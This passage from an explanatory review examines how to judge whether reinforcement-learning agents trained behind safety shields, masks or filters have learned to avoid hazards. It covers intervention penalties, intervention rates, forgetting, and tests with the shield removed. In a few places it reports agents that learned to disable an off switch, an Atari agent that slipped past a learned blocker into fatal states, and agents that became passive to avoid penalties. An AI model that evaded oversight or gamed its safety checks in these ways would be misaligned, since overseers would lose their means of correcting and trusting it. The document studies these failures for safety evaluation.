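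One of the two ways engineers can build such a filter into training is to treat it as part of the environment, so that the algorithm receives only proposals and their results. Many algorithms train a second network, the critic, to estimate the return from each action, and adjust the policy in the direction that raises this estimate. With the filter in the environment, an accurate critic gives all aliased proposals the same value, so its estimate does not change in the direction that leads back to safety. Markgraf and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated quadrotor in a single fixed state. Over 50 updates, the policy's proposals never entered the safe set, although the best action lay inside it.

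Alternatively, engineers can treat the filter as the last layer of the policy. The critic then evaluates only executed actions, and the algorithm calculates how changing the proposal would change the executed action. When the robot proposes too much sideways speed, a slightly slower proposal has no effect because the filter corrects it to the same command. The learning signal disappears in the same direction as before, but at a different point in the calculation.

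Markgraf and colleagues prove that the two arrangements have the same optimal value. The individual updates are also identical for one family of algorithms, which have stochastic policies and critics that estimate the value of states instead of actions. With deterministic policies, the second arrangement is worse because its gradient is exactly zero, whereas in the first an imperfect critic may slope slightly where it should be flat, which can nudge the proposal in a useful direction. Both arrangements optimise the executed behaviour, so neither reliably trains the network to make its own proposals safe.

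### Penalties and corrected actions

The simplest remedy is an intervention penalty. Hamilton and colleagues subtracted a fixed amount from the reward each time their system intervened, 1 in a pendulum task and 0.001 in a spacecraft docking task, so that the agent would learn to distinguish safe actions from unsafe ones. In the walkway example, the penalty has to exceed about 0.14 to discourage the sidestep from the start. A penalty of 0.1 would leave the sidestep with a reward of 0.9, still above the average of 0.87, so training would at first continue to encourage it.

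A fixed penalty separates safe proposals from unsafe ones but treats all unsafe proposals alike. Markgraf and colleagues describe a common alternative, w‖u − u′‖², where u is the proposed action, u′ is the executed one and w sets the strength. If the shield reduces sideways proposals of 0.3, 0.5 and 2 metres per second to 0.2, the penalties with w = 1 are 0.01, 0.09 and 3.24. The penalty now grows with the size of the correction, and because it is part of the reward, the agent also learns to avoid actions that lead to later interventions. When engineers add the same quantity directly to the policy's training loss, it covers only the current step and can move proposals only as far as the boundary of the safe set.

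Penalties can also keep an agent from learning its task. Huang and Ontañón trained agents to gather resources in a strategy game with penalties of 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 for invalid actions. On the smallest map, the agents with the largest penalty ended up selecting no invalid units but also gathering nothing. They had probably learned that doing very little is safest, like the passive robot. Agents trained with masking instead of penalties solved the task on every map.

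Another remedy is to store the executed action instead of the proposed one, which Hamilton and colleagues call the corrected-action configuration. This makes the data accurate, because a step forward now gets the credit for moving the robot forward. But the data still contain no sidesteps at the edge. The table gives the average first update to each logit in the walkway example. When the algorithm credits the proposed action, this update is the action's probability times its advantage.

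| Training arrangement | Step forward | Sidestep | Stand still |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | +0.42 | −0.39 | −0.03 |
| Mask | +0.12 | 0 | −0.12 |
| Shield substitutes a step forward | +0.06 | +0.03 | −0.09 |
| Shield substitutes standing still | +0.24 | −0.18 | −0.06 |
| Step forward substituted, penalty of 0.5 | +0.15 | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| Step forward substituted, executed action stored | +0.09 | 0 | −0.09 |

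Storing the executed action stops training from encouraging the sidestep, but on average training doesn't discourage the sidestep either. As with a mask, the sidestep becomes rarer only because training increases the agent's preference for the step forward.

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) proves that Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state, will learn the best policy for the environment without interventions if it credits the executed action and executes every action in every state infinitely often. A working shield violates the second condition because it never lets the robot execute the fatal actions, so the proof does not show that the robot would learn behind its shield how to cross an unshielded walkway. The estimated values of the fatal actions depend on how the programmer initialised them and,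 in a neural network, on what the agent has learned about other states.

Two other designs are meant to supply the missing information. In one, which Hamilton and colleagues describe but leave for future work, the algorithm stores both the executed action and an estimate of what the agent's unsafe proposal would have led to. It is the only one of these methods in which the agent learns from a predicted outcome instead of from the shield's response. In the other, Zabounidis and colleagues trained a masked network to also predict which actions the mask would allow. Its predictions were 99 per cent accurate, and the correlation between its activations in valid and invalid states dropped to about 0.4. Such a network models the mask's rule, but the extra prediction task does not by itself make the policy obey it.

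### Rewards shaped by a barrier function

Yang and colleagues base both their training filter and their reward for safe proposals on the same barrier function h, which falls to zero at the boundary of the safe set. They keep the filter during training because a reward alone does not prevent accidents and depends heavily on its weight. For a proposed velocity v, the filter requires ∇h·v ≥ −αh. The left side is the rate at which v would change h, and α is a constant that sets how fast the robot may approach the boundary. If v_safe is the filtered velocity, the added reward is

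r = min(∇h·v + αh, 0) + [exp(−‖v − v_safe‖²/σ²) − 1].

The first term is zero if the proposal satisfies the filter's condition; otherwise it is minus the shortfall. The second term is zero if the filter changes nothing and approaches −1 as the correction grows, at a rate set by σ.

Suppose h is the robot's distance from the edge in metres, the robot is 0.2 metres away, α is 1 and σ is 0.5. The robot may approach the edge at up to 0.2 metres per second. If it proposes 0.5 metres per second, the first term is −0.3 and the second is about −0.3, for a total of about −0.6. If it proposes 2, the terms are −1.8 and −1. In a navigation task, Yang and colleagues multiplied the whole expression by 100. Reaching the goal earned 1 and progress towards it earned at most 20 per step, so the penalty for an unsafe proposal could easily exceed the reward it gained.

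In this example both terms depend only on the excess speed, so the second adds no information about where the danger is. The first keeps growing with the excess, while the second levels off. Unlike a fixed penalty, this reward uses a speed limit that shrinks as the robot nears the edge. To avoid losing reward, a policy that uses the space near the edge has to track its distance from the edge, or something that varies with that distance. Of these designs, this one probably gives the agent the strongest incentive to represent the hazard. But the agent gets no signal about a drop that the designer left out of h.

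All penalties for intervention share this limitation, so they may produce the penalty-avoiding robot instead of the hazard-avoiding one. An agent can also reduce interventions by interfering with the mechanism that intervenes. Langlois and Everitt tested four learning algorithms on a grid where a supervisor might stop the agent unless it first disabled its off switch. Two learned to disable the switch, even though being stopped carried no penalty beyond the lost reward. They also mention an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce inputs that made a learned filter wrongly allow its actions. A small walking robot with a fixed shield may have no such opportunity, but under an intervention penalty it would gain reward by finding one.

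### What the measurements should show

If a masked agent has learned only which permitted action is best, its blocked probability should be low in states where one permitted action is clearly best and much higher where several are about equally good. An agent that avoids the hazard itself should have a low blocked probability in both kinds of state. Averaging blocked probability over all states would hide this difference.

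If a post-shield replaces unsafe actions without penalising the agent, the intervention rate need not fall during training, and it may rise if the substitute actions help with the task. If the rate falls only when the substitutes hinder the task, the agent has probably learned to avoid that hindrance. With an intervention penalty, the rate should fall whether the substitutes help or hinder, because the penalty directly trains the agent to avoid interventions. A low rate is therefore weaker evidence that the agent has learned about the hazard.

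If training has moved an agent's proposed actions only as far as the boundary of the safe set, the agent should be fragile with the shield off, because a small error takes it outside the set. Even an agent that proposes safer actions may recover badly from a mistake. A working shield keeps the agent out of every state where the shield could not guarantee safety, so the agent has no experience of acting in those states.

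## How often the shield intervenes

The easiest evidence to collect about what a shielded agent has learned is a log of the shield's interventions. A post-shield already checks every proposed action, so keeping the log takes almost no extra work, and it doesn't require switching the shield off or risking an accident. An agent that has internalised its constraint should seldom need correction if the shield's rule is accurate. But an agent may seldom need correction for other reasons, and even a dangerous policy can have a very low intervention rate.

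### Counting interventions

The intervention rate is the share of steps on which the shield changes the proposed action. Evaluators can also report the average number of interventions per episode, or the share of episodes with at least one. Counting interventions requires a convention, because one step may contain several rejected proposals. For example, *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes a shield that rejects an action and makes the agent choose again.

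Counting interventions ignores their size. For continuous actions, *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) also measures the size of each correction, as the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions. The two measures can rank agents in opposite orders. Suppose one robot exceeds the sideways speed limit by 0.01 metres per second on all ten edge steps of every crossing, while another exceeds it by 1 metre per second on one edge step in a hundred. The first robot's intervention rate is a hundred times higher, but the second robot's average total squared correction per crossing is a hundred times larger. Correction size is also an imperfect measure of danger, since a small excess right at the edge can do more harm than a large one further away.

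With a pre-shield, there are no interventions to count. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) compared several shielded controllers for a simulated car and listed interventions as "not applicable" for the one that had only ever had safe actions to choose from.

*Towards Responsible AI*, a doctoral thesis by Cano Córdoba (2025), defines an interference set for both post-shields and pre-shields. The set is made up of histories, where a history is all past observations and actions in an episode plus the current observation. For a post-shield, it contains every history in which the agent has a nonzero probability of proposing an action that the shield would change. For a pre-shield, it contains every history in which the agent would have a nonzero probability of choosing a forbidden action if it could choose freely among all actions.

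This definition is useful for comparing shields but too coarse for grading most learned policies. A softmax policy gives every action some probability, so its interference set contains every history in which the shield forbids anything. A robot that gives the fatal sidestep a probability of 0.3 has the same interference set as one that gives it a probability of one in a billion. Blocked probability keeps this difference. In state s it is

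B(s) = the sum of π(a|s) over all actions a that the shield forbids in s,

where π(a|s) is the probability that the unmasked policy gives to action a. Evaluators can calculate it exactly from the network's output, without waiting for the agent to draw a forbidden action.

### What a rate of 0.2 per cent can mean

Suppose a robot behind a post-shield proposes the fatal sidestep on 2 per cent of its edge steps. Each crossing has 100 steps, ten of them at the edge, so the shield intervenes on average 0.2 times per crossing, or on 0.2 per cent of all steps. Despite this low rate, the robot would fall in 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent, of crossings without the shield, because a sidestep on any of the ten edge steps would be fatal.

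Other robots with the same intervention rate would fall much more or less often:

| Robot | Interventions, share of all steps | Crossings with a fall if the shield were off |
|---|---|---|
| Proposes the sidestep on 2% of its ten edge steps | 0.2% | 18% |
| Proposes it on every edge step in 2% of crossings, and never in the others | 0.2% | 2% |
| Goes to the edge for only one step per crossing, and proposes it there 20% of the time | 0.2% | 20% |
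| Proposes it on 2% of edge steps, on a walkway ten times as long | 0.2% | 87% |

Interventions cluster in practice, as in the second row. In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) trained agents to balance a pendulum under run time assurance, then tested them on one with 30 per cent less mass. The backup controller took over on 30 per cent of steps on average, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points across episodes. Episodes that began near upright went smoothly, while those that began at larger angles led to one override after another.

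The share of episodes with at least one intervention is a better guide to the danger. Until the shield first intervenes, a shielded run matches an unshielded run of the same frozen policy, so the share of shielded crossings with an intervention estimates the share of unshielded crossings in which the robot would take a forbidden action. For a masked agent, the chance of finishing an unmasked episode without a forbidden action is the average, over masked episodes, of the product of 1 − B(s) across all steps. Ten edge steps with a blocked probability of 0.02 again give a chance of 0.98¹⁰.

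Both estimates assume that the policy cannot detect the shield. They also predict the rate of forbidden actions, which equals the accident rate only if the shield forbids exactly the actions that cause accidents.

To measure what the agent does near danger, evaluators can divide the number of interventions by the number of hazardous steps instead of all steps. The overall rate is h × p, where h is the share of steps on which the shield forbids at least one action and p is the rate of intervention on those steps. The first robot in the table has h = 0.1 and p = 0.02, and the third has h = 0.01 and p = 0.2, so both have an overall rate of 0.002. The factor h can be very small. In a task where an agent has to keep a ball bouncing, Brorholt and colleagues' shield forces the agent to hit the ball in only a small region of states. In most other safe states it allows both hitting and waiting, so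 no policy could trigger it there.

A reliable estimate of how often the shield intervenes in hazardous states requires many hazardous steps. If a robot takes 1,000 edge steps without an intervention, and the steps are independent, the 95 per cent upper limit on p, the probability of an intervention at each edge step, is about 0.3 per cent. With about ten edge steps per crossing, that still allows a fall in about 3 per cent of unshielded crossings.

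### Why the rate can fall

Most agents explore by sometimes acting at random to find out what works, and they usually explore less as training goes on. Haroon and colleagues' deep Q-networks (neural versions of Q-learning) began with entirely random actions and cut the random share to 5 per cent within the first 1,900 of a million steps. If the walkway robot picks one of its three actions at random with probability ε and otherwise steps forward, it proposes the sidestep at the edge with probability ε/3. Reducing ε from 0.3 to 0.06 lowers that probability from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, and turning exploration off lowers it to zero, even if the network has not changed. Evaluators can avoid this confound by calculating what the network would propose without exploration.

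The intervention rate can also fall because the agent visits the hazard less. If the robot proposes the sidestep on 20 per cent of its edge steps but cuts its edge steps from ten per crossing to one, its overall rate falls from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent. It may have learned to stay safe by keeping away from the edge, or it may simply have found a quicker route through the middle. In either case, it still proposes the sidestep on 20 per cent of edge steps, so if a row of crates later forced it along the edge for all ten steps, it would fall in 89 per cent of unshielded crossings.

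Passivity has a similar effect. In Haroon and colleagues' experiments, the agent chose both a control input and how long to hold it, and earned more reward for longer holds. The shield overrode inputs that it predicted would tip the system too far. Eight pendulum agents trained with PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm, differed only in the size of this reward. At their best checkpoints (the saved versions with the highest reward per step), three had no overrides and held every input for the shortest time allowed, 0.05 seconds. They had given up on longer holds, the part of the task that carried the risk. The other five had override rates of between 5 and 81 per cent. Recording performance alongside interventions makes such passivity easy to spot.

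An agent's intervention rate can fall because the shield has changed. Saunders and colleagues used a neural network as the shield, blocking any action whose danger score exceeded a threshold. They suggest starting with a very low threshold, which blocks many harmless actions, and raising it until the agent can learn the task. The intervention rate would fall each time the threshold rose, even if the agent learned nothing. In the extreme case, which Cano Córdoba calls the transparent shield, the shield permits every action and so never intervenes. To compare agents from different stages of training, evaluators should run them all behind the same shield.

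The number of interventions also depends on which action the shield substitutes, because that action determines the agent's next state. Brorholt and colleagues trained a controller without a shield to follow another car closely, then added a shield afterwards. When the shield chose at random among the safe actions, it intervened 13.5 times on average. Choosing substitutes to minimise interventions lowered the average to 11.4, while choosing them to minimise the cost of driving raised it to 17.4. The controller was identical in all three cases, so none of this variation reflects what it had learned.

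Finally, an agent can learn to avoid the shield's trigger without avoiding the hazard. This happened in an experiment by Saunders and colleagues, in which an agent played *Road Runner*, a video game where a coyote chases the player's bird. Dying at the right moment on the first level lets the player repeat it, which earns a weak player more points than going on to the second. The researchers trained a network called the Blocker on a human's decisions about which actions to stop, and it prevented the usual form of this exploit. But after 16 million frames, the agent learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. The Blocker presumably failed to detect the danger because this position looked so different from the usual ones. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight, but a log of interventions would not have shown these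 deaths, because the Blocker let the fatal actions through.

A shield with fixed rules can also miss some disturbances. Haroon and colleagues simulated a quadrotor with a shield that monitored mainly its tilt. When they pushed the aircraft up or down with extra thrust, the override rate stayed at about 1 per cent however hard they pushed, because the disturbance hardly affected the tilt.

### Why the rate can stay high

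A capable agent may trigger its shield often because its task rewards it for working near the limit. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained a simulated drone to follow a figure-eight path that reached slightly beyond the area where the safety filter allowed it to fly. A drone that followed the path perfectly would have triggered the filter on every lap. The filter simulated the drone's future motion and made the smallest correction that kept the drone safe. Some of the agents received a penalty proportional to the squared size of each correction.

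The researchers trained each version five times. They counted violations of the limits during training, and measured how abruptly the motor commands changed in the final flights with the filter on. Abrupt changes are a sign of chattering, in which a controller keeps pushing against a limit and the filter keeps stopping it. With the filter and safe starting positions, between 0.22 and 0.23 per cent of training steps violated a limit, whether the penalty weight was 0.1 or 100. These violations happened because the researchers had softened the limits slightly. The abruptness measure fell from 9.4 to 3.0 as the weight increased. The agents' proposed actions had evidently changed a great deal, as their flights with the filter off confirmed, but the violation count barely changed because it depended on the executed actions.

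Fewer corrections did not always come with a higher score. The drone scored highest, at 214 out of a possible 250, with a penalty weight of 1, and its score fell to 202 with a weight of 100. The agent under the heavier penalty may have kept further from the limits than the task required.

Good performance does not always require frequent overrides, though. As Haroon and colleagues increased the reward for holding inputs longer, the override rate of their best deep Q-network checkpoints for the quadrotor rose from almost zero to about 2 per cent of steps, while the average holding time roughly doubled to 0.28 seconds. But an agent trained with soft actor-critic, an algorithm suited to continuous actions, held its inputs for 0.31 seconds with no overrides. The Q-networks' overrides were probably due more to a weakness of the learning method than to a need to work near the limit.

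An overcautious shield also raises the intervention rate. If its map still shows a drop that builders have filled in, the shield will stop the robot every time it tries to cross, even if the robot avoids real hazards. Evaluators with an accurate simulator can run each blocked action in it and count the interventions that prevented an accident separately from those that did not.

### Forgetting the hazard

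A low rate may also not last. Saunders and colleagues had a person watch an agent play *Pong* for about four hours and block it whenever its paddle was about to enter a forbidden zone at the bottom of the screen. The Blocker then took over. Every blocked attempt carried a penalty larger than anything the agent could win in a game. During the human's shift, the agent tried to enter the zone about once every 166 observations. After 200,000 frames, the rate had fallen to about once every 100,000 observations.

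But the rate never reached zero, and one attempt per 100,000 frames amounted to roughly one per 100 games. The agent sampled its actions from its policy's probabilities, so the remaining attempts might have been unlikely actions drawn by chance. Saunders and colleagues tested this by making the agent always take its most probable action and switching learning off.

| | Attempts per game, learning on | Attempts per game, learning off |
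|---|---|---|
| Actions drawn at random from the policy | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Most probable action only | 0.079 | 0 |

The attempts became more frequent when the agent took only its most probable action while still learning. They should have become less frequent if unlucky sampling had been the main cause. They fell only when learning stopped, which suggests that the agent kept forgetting what it had learned. Long after it had mastered the game, the probability of the forbidden move under its policy still varied between one in a billion and three in ten.

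Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, explain how this happens. A simple agent that stores a separate value for each state keeps what it has learned about a dangerous state even if it never goes back. In a neural network, updates for other states can erase that knowledge. As the agent gets better at avoiding a hazard, the hazard makes up an ever smaller part of its training data, until almost nothing in the data prevents the policy from drifting back. The agent then has to repeat the mistake to relearn that the state is dangerous. A large penalty stops helping once the bad experiences have dropped out of the data.

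Many agents train on small batches drawn from a buffer of, say, the last million steps. If an agent attempted an unsafe action once per 100,000 steps, the buffer would hold about ten attempts. With batches of 32 steps, only about one update in 3,000 would include any of them.

Lipton and colleagues' remedy is a second network, the fear model, which learns to predict whether a catastrophe will follow within a set number of steps. It trains on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states from two permanent stores, so it doesn't forget the dangerous ones. The main agent receives a penalty of λ times the predicted probability of catastrophe. Lipton and colleagues prove that, with an accurate fear model, the penalty lowers the agent's average reward by at most λε if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in the danger zone. This guarantee is less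 useful for tasks like the walkway, where the best route runs along the edge for a tenth of its length. With λ = 0.5, the possible loss is 0.05, compared with 0.005 for a route that runs along the edge for a hundredth of its length.

A perfect shield would prevent every catastrophe, so the store of dangerous states would stay empty. Engineers could fill it with the states that led up to interventions, but the fear model would then learn the shield's rule, including its mistakes.

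Forgetting also makes any single measurement unreliable, since the policy may have been frozen at a good moment or a bad one. Haroon and colleagues' quadrotor Q-networks, trained with the highest reward for long holding times, needed overrides on about 2 per cent of steps at their best checkpoints but on 12 per cent at the end of training. Evaluators should therefore measure the override rate at many checkpoints, with learning off each time. An agent that keeps learning after deployment needs continued monitoring, and Saunders and colleagues never remove their Blocker.

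### Which explanations a low rate excludes

A low intervention rate can rule out only one of the six robots with the same safe record, the one that relies on its shield. A falling rate isn't enough to rule it out. If the robot's unsafe proposals at the edge fall from 20 per cent to 2 per cent, it has improved greatly but still depends on its shield in nearly one crossing out of five. To rule out reliance, evaluators need a rate close to zero on hazardous steps, measured over enough of those steps and at several checkpoints. Even then, they have ruled it out only for the kinds of state the robot visited.

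The other five robots all propose safe actions on the familiar walkway while the shield is on, so evaluators cannot use a low intervention rate to distinguish them. Evaluators can largely rule out penalty avoidance if the agent never received a penalty for interventions and the shield's substitute actions didn't slow it down. But in that case, training gave the agent little reason to stop proposing unsafe actions, so an intervention rate near zero would need explaining.

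## Behaviour with the shield removed

An intervention log records what an agent proposes while its shield is on. To learn how the agent behaves without the shield, evaluators have to switch it off. Some engineers intend to do this anyway. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) describes a shield for agents that sometimes misread what they see. It suggests that the shield "may be discarded" once training has produced an optimal policy, but that keeping it is useful when the policy has no safety guarantees. A policy that is optimal with a shield may be dangerous without one, so someone has to test it unshielded before the shield is discarded.

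### Two comparisons

Hamilton and colleagues run the same agent with the shield on and off, and count a large drop in reward and success with it off as a sign that the agent depends on the shield.

Suppose a robot completes 95 per cent of its crossings with the shield on and 60 per cent with it off. The drop shows that the robot needs its shield, but not that training with the shield harmed it. A robot trained without a shield might also complete 60 per cent of unshielded crossings, or only 40 per cent. Evaluators therefore need to train a comparison agent in the same way but without the shield, and test both agents with the shield on and off. They can then see whether the shield-trained agent needs the shield by comparing its own two results, and what difference the shield made to learning by comparing the two agents' unshielded results.

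The comparison agent has to be given the same conditions and tuning as the shielded agent. When Hamilton and colleagues tried to reproduce earlier comparisons of safe and ordinary reinforcement learning, they found that some researchers had given the safe agents easier starting positions or had tuned only the safe method. Others had let the simulation continue after a crash, so the ordinary agents also had to learn to recover. When Hamilton and colleagues removed these differences, almost all of the claimed improvements disappeared.

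Learning has to stop before the test, so Hamilton and colleagues froze each network and then ran the final policy 100 times. Evaluators also have to decide how the frozen policy picks its actions. The robot that gives the fatal sidestep a probability of 0.3 at the edge will nearly always fall if it samples its actions from the policy's probabilities, but never if it always takes the most probable action. Yang and colleagues do something similar to the second option, using the mean of the action distribution when they deploy their policies. Either choice is reasonable, but the result applies only to a robot that picks its actions the same way after the test.

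### After the first mistake

Runs with and without the shield can differ greatly after the first point where the shield would have intervened, because the unshielded agent then enters states it has never experienced.

For example, suppose the shield on a wider walkway keeps the robot off a strip one pace wide beside the drop, so the robot has never stood there. With the shield off, it has a 1 per cent chance of stepping onto the strip at each of ten steps, so it does so in nearly 10 per cent of crossings. Training has not favoured any action on the strip, so the robot may be equally likely to continue along it, step back to safety or step over the edge. About half of its visits to the strip will then end in a fall, which means a fall in nearly 5 per cent of crossings. A robot that had learned to step back would step onto the strip in as many crossings but never fall, and an intervention log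 could not show this difference.

Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, give a condition under which such mistakes stay small. Theirs is a barrier-function filter, which lets h fall no faster than αh, and they define the residual ν as the amount by which an unfiltered action breaks this rule. If the policy sets the robot's velocity directly and each time step lasts Δt, then

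h(next) ≥ (1 − αΔt)h(now) − Δt·ν.

Therefore, if ν never exceeds some limit, h never falls below minus that limit divided by α, however long the robot runs. Suppose h is the distance in metres to a line drawn 10 centimetres short of the drop, and α is 1 per second. At the drop itself, h is −0.1, and the filter's rule would require the robot to retreat at 0.1 metres per second. A robot whose residual ν is always below 0.1 may retreat more slowly than that, but it cannot move any further forward.

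The condition has to hold on both sides of the line, but ordinary shielded training gives the robot no practice beyond it. A robot that acts at random on the strip has a large residual there, and the guarantee doesn't apply.

### How many episodes and how many agents

If a policy fails with probability p in each episode, the chance of no failures in n independent episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is the approximate 95 per cent upper confidence limit on p after n episodes without a failure (the rule of three). A robot that makes 1,000 crossings without a fall might still have a fall rate as high as 0.3 per cent, which at 50 crossings a day would be about one fall a week. To lower the limit to one fall in 100,000 crossings, evaluators would need 300,000 crossings without a fall.

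Training also depends partly on chance. A random seed sets the network's initial weights and the random choices it makes while exploring, and two agents that differ only in their seeds can behave very differently. Testing one network for a thousand episodes therefore gives little evidence about other networks trained the same way. If three out of three networks pass, the training method could still, at the same level of confidence, produce failing networks up to 63 per cent of the time. If ten out of ten pass, that upper limit falls to 26 per cent.

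Pooling episodes from several networks can hide differences between them. Suppose ten agents run 100 episodes each and succeed in 34 per cent overall. If all ten are equally good, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points. But if three or four always succeed and the others always fail, the effective sample size is ten and the margin is nearly 30 points. Hamilton and colleagues obtained a 34 per cent success rate in one experiment and take the large standard deviation of 0.47 as evidence that some seeds produced dependent agents and others didn't. They may be right, but any yes-or-no outcome that occurs 34 per cent of the time has a standard deviation of 0.47, even if the agents are identical. Results for each seed would show whether the agents differed.

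### Results with the shield on and off

Four studies allow both comparisons. Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents, using ten seeds in each of 88 set-ups. In their docking tasks, a spacecraft starts 100 to 150 metres from another and has to come within 20 metres of it at no more than 0.2 metres per second. The shield enforces a speed limit that is about 0.4 metres per second at 100 metres and falls as the spacecraft gets closer. The table gives results for agents trained with PPO behind a shield that uses simulation to check whether a backup controller could still keep the spacecraft safe.

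*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) used a two-player version of *Snake*. A snake wins by eating all its apples first or by making its opponent crash into it. The shield blocks turns that carry too high a risk of collision within the next few moves. The researchers rewarded the agent in the table for winning either way, which encouraged it to cut across its opponent. Some versions of the agent also lost 100 points for every turn the shield blocked.

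Huang and Ontañón removed the mask from agents that had learned to gather resources in a strategy game, using four seeds per map. Yang and colleagues tested a simulated robot in 1,000 random layouts, where it had to reach a goal among obstacles.

| Study and measure | Version | Trained with shield, tested with it | Trained with shield, tested without | Trained and tested without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
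| Hamilton and colleagues, docking in two dimensions, success | No penalty | 92% | 34% | 27% |
| | Penalty | 73% | 46% | 93% |
| The same, in three dimensions | No penalty | 50% | 44% | 27% |
| | Penalty | 89% | 92% | 79% |
| Könighofer and colleagues, wins in 1,000 games | No penalty | 906 | 698 | 870 |
| | Penalty, strict shield | 919 | 776 | 870 |
| | Penalty, permissive shield | 925 | 741 | 870 |
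| Huang and Ontañón, return out of 40 | Smallest map | 40 | 33.5 | 30.3 |
| | Largest map | 40 | 17.4 | 0.5 |
| Yang and colleagues, success | No safety reward | 98.8% | 38.7% | 51.4% |
| | Safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% | 91.9% |

In the docking rows with a penalty, the shielded agents lost reward for interventions and the comparison agents lost it for speeding. The comparison agent in *Snake* had no shield and so no intervention penalty, but it lost 100 points whenever it lost a game.

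### Needing the shield and being worse for it

In two-dimensional docking without a penalty, the success rate of agents trained with the shield fell from 92 to 34 per cent when it was turned off. Hamilton and colleagues treat this as learned dependence, which they say can arise only in agents that train with a shield. But agents trained without one also did much better with the shield on, docking in 73 per cent of episodes, compared with 27 per cent when it was off. By the definition of dependence, both groups needed the shield, and the group that had trained with it did slightly better without it than the other group.

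Without the shield, the shield-trained agents broke the speed limit on about 148 steps of an average episode of 176. The shield had been braking for them, as it also did for agents trained without it, probably because neither group had much incentive to slow down.

The difference between the two comparisons is even clearer in the strategy game. Without the mask, the average return fell from 40 to 33.5 on the smallest map, and to 25.9, 17.3 and 17.4 as the maps grew. On the two largest maps, the agents spent 150 to 165 of at most 200 steps trying to command a unit that wasn't there. Yet agents trained with neither a mask nor a penalty earned 30.3 on the smallest map and no more than 1 on any other. The mask-trained agents still depended on the mask, but they had learned far more with it than they would have without it. The game ignored invalid commands, so the agents could keep earning reward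 despite their mistakes, whereas a robot that chose fatal actions at that rate would not have survived long enough to earn any.

In *Snake* and in the navigation task without a safety reward, training with the shield made agents perform worse without it. Over 1,000 unshielded games, the snake trained with a shield won 172 fewer than the snake trained without one. Chance in those games would account for a difference of about 35. Könighofer and colleagues conclude that agents trained with a shield still need it after training. They compared only one policy from each kind of training, so luck in training could explain some of the gap. But they also tested the agents in 1,000 unshielded games after every 10,000 training steps, and the agent trained without a shield stayed ahead.

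These results are compatible if a shield does most harm where it prevents an agent from learning something it would otherwise have learned. The unshielded snake lost 100 points for a fatal collision, and the unshielded navigation agent also lost reward for hitting things. In docking without a penalty, speeding did not directly reduce the agents' reward, so the shield had no such learning to prevent. Two-dimensional docking with a penalty also fits, since the agents trained without a shield docked twice as often as the shield-trained ones. However, they also had a stronger incentive, because they lost at least 0.1 for each step over the limit, while the shield-trained agents lost only 0.001 for each intervention. Three-dimensional docking does not fit, because the shield-trained agents did better there under the same penalties. Since one extra dimension reversed a result based on ten seeds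 per group, the training method alone is unlikely to predict dependence on the shield.

### When nothing changes

If performance stays the same after the shield is removed, the agent may not need it, but Hamilton and colleagues' appendix contains several cases where the unchanged performance has other explanations.

A different docking shield checked the speed limit directly instead of simulating a backup controller. Agents trained with this shield but without an intervention penalty did not learn to keep to the limit. With the shield off, they broke it on about 155 of 230 steps. They still docked in 83 per cent of episodes, compared with 85 per cent with the shield on, because success required only a gentle enough docking, whatever the spacecraft had done on the way. Their average reward was −22.5 with the shield and −18.3 without, compared with about 2 for agents that kept to the limit,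 which suggests that they had been speeding with the shield on too. If so, the shield wasn't working, and switching it off would change little. Agents trained with an intervention penalty had evidently learned to control their speed. They docked in 88 per cent of episodes with the shield on and 89 per cent with it off, and broke the limit about once per episode without it.

In two-dimensional docking, agents trained with soft actor-critic succeeded in fewer than 6 per cent of episodes even with a shield on, so their success rate had little room to fall when it was removed. Hamilton and colleagues report that dependence on the shield was less common with this algorithm than with PPO, but in these tasks it would have been hard to detect from the success rate. It is more apparent in the violations. With the shield that checked speed directly, agents without a penalty needed 148 interventions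 per episode, and with it off they committed 398 violations.

A shield can also cause an agent to fail. In three-dimensional docking, one shield intervened on every step. Agents trained without it, but with a penalty for speeding, docked in 80 per cent of episodes on their own and in 3 per cent with the shield on. An evaluator who tested them only with the shield on would have concluded that they had barely learned to dock.

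The same appendix shows that a removal test and an intervention log can give very different results. A filter that makes small, early corrections intervened about 135 times per episode on agents trained with a speeding penalty but without the filter. When those agents flew without it, they broke the speed limit about 1.2 times per episode, so most of the corrections had not prevented a violation.

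### How much a penalty helps

Penalising blocked turns raised the snake's unshielded wins only from 698 to 776 after training with a strict shield and 741 with a permissive one, and the difference between the two shields could be due to chance. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalty was badly timed. It punished a turn that might lead to a collision several moves later, so the agent had to connect the turn with a danger it never experienced, whereas an unshielded agent is punished when it crashes.

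Storing the executed action instead of the proposed one removes the false credit for unsafe proposals, but it worked badly with PPO. When the shield was on, Hamilton and colleagues' agents trained this way kept a pendulum up for all 200 steps, with about 28 interventions per episode. Without the shield, they lasted 65 steps on average. Every other kind of PPO agent in this task lasted the full 200 steps without the shield, including agents trained behind it with no penalty. The task is probably easy enough that an agent rewarded for keeping the pendulum upright learns to stay inside the limits whether or not they are enforced.

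### Testing a claim of internalisation

Yang and colleagues say that their method, CBF-RL, internalises safety constraints in the policy, and the removal test at first seems to support this strongly. After training with the filter alone, success fell from 98.8 to 38.7 per cent when the filter was switched off, below the 51.4 per cent of an agent that had neither the filter nor the reward for safe proposals. After training with both, success fell only from 99.0 to 92.7 per cent.

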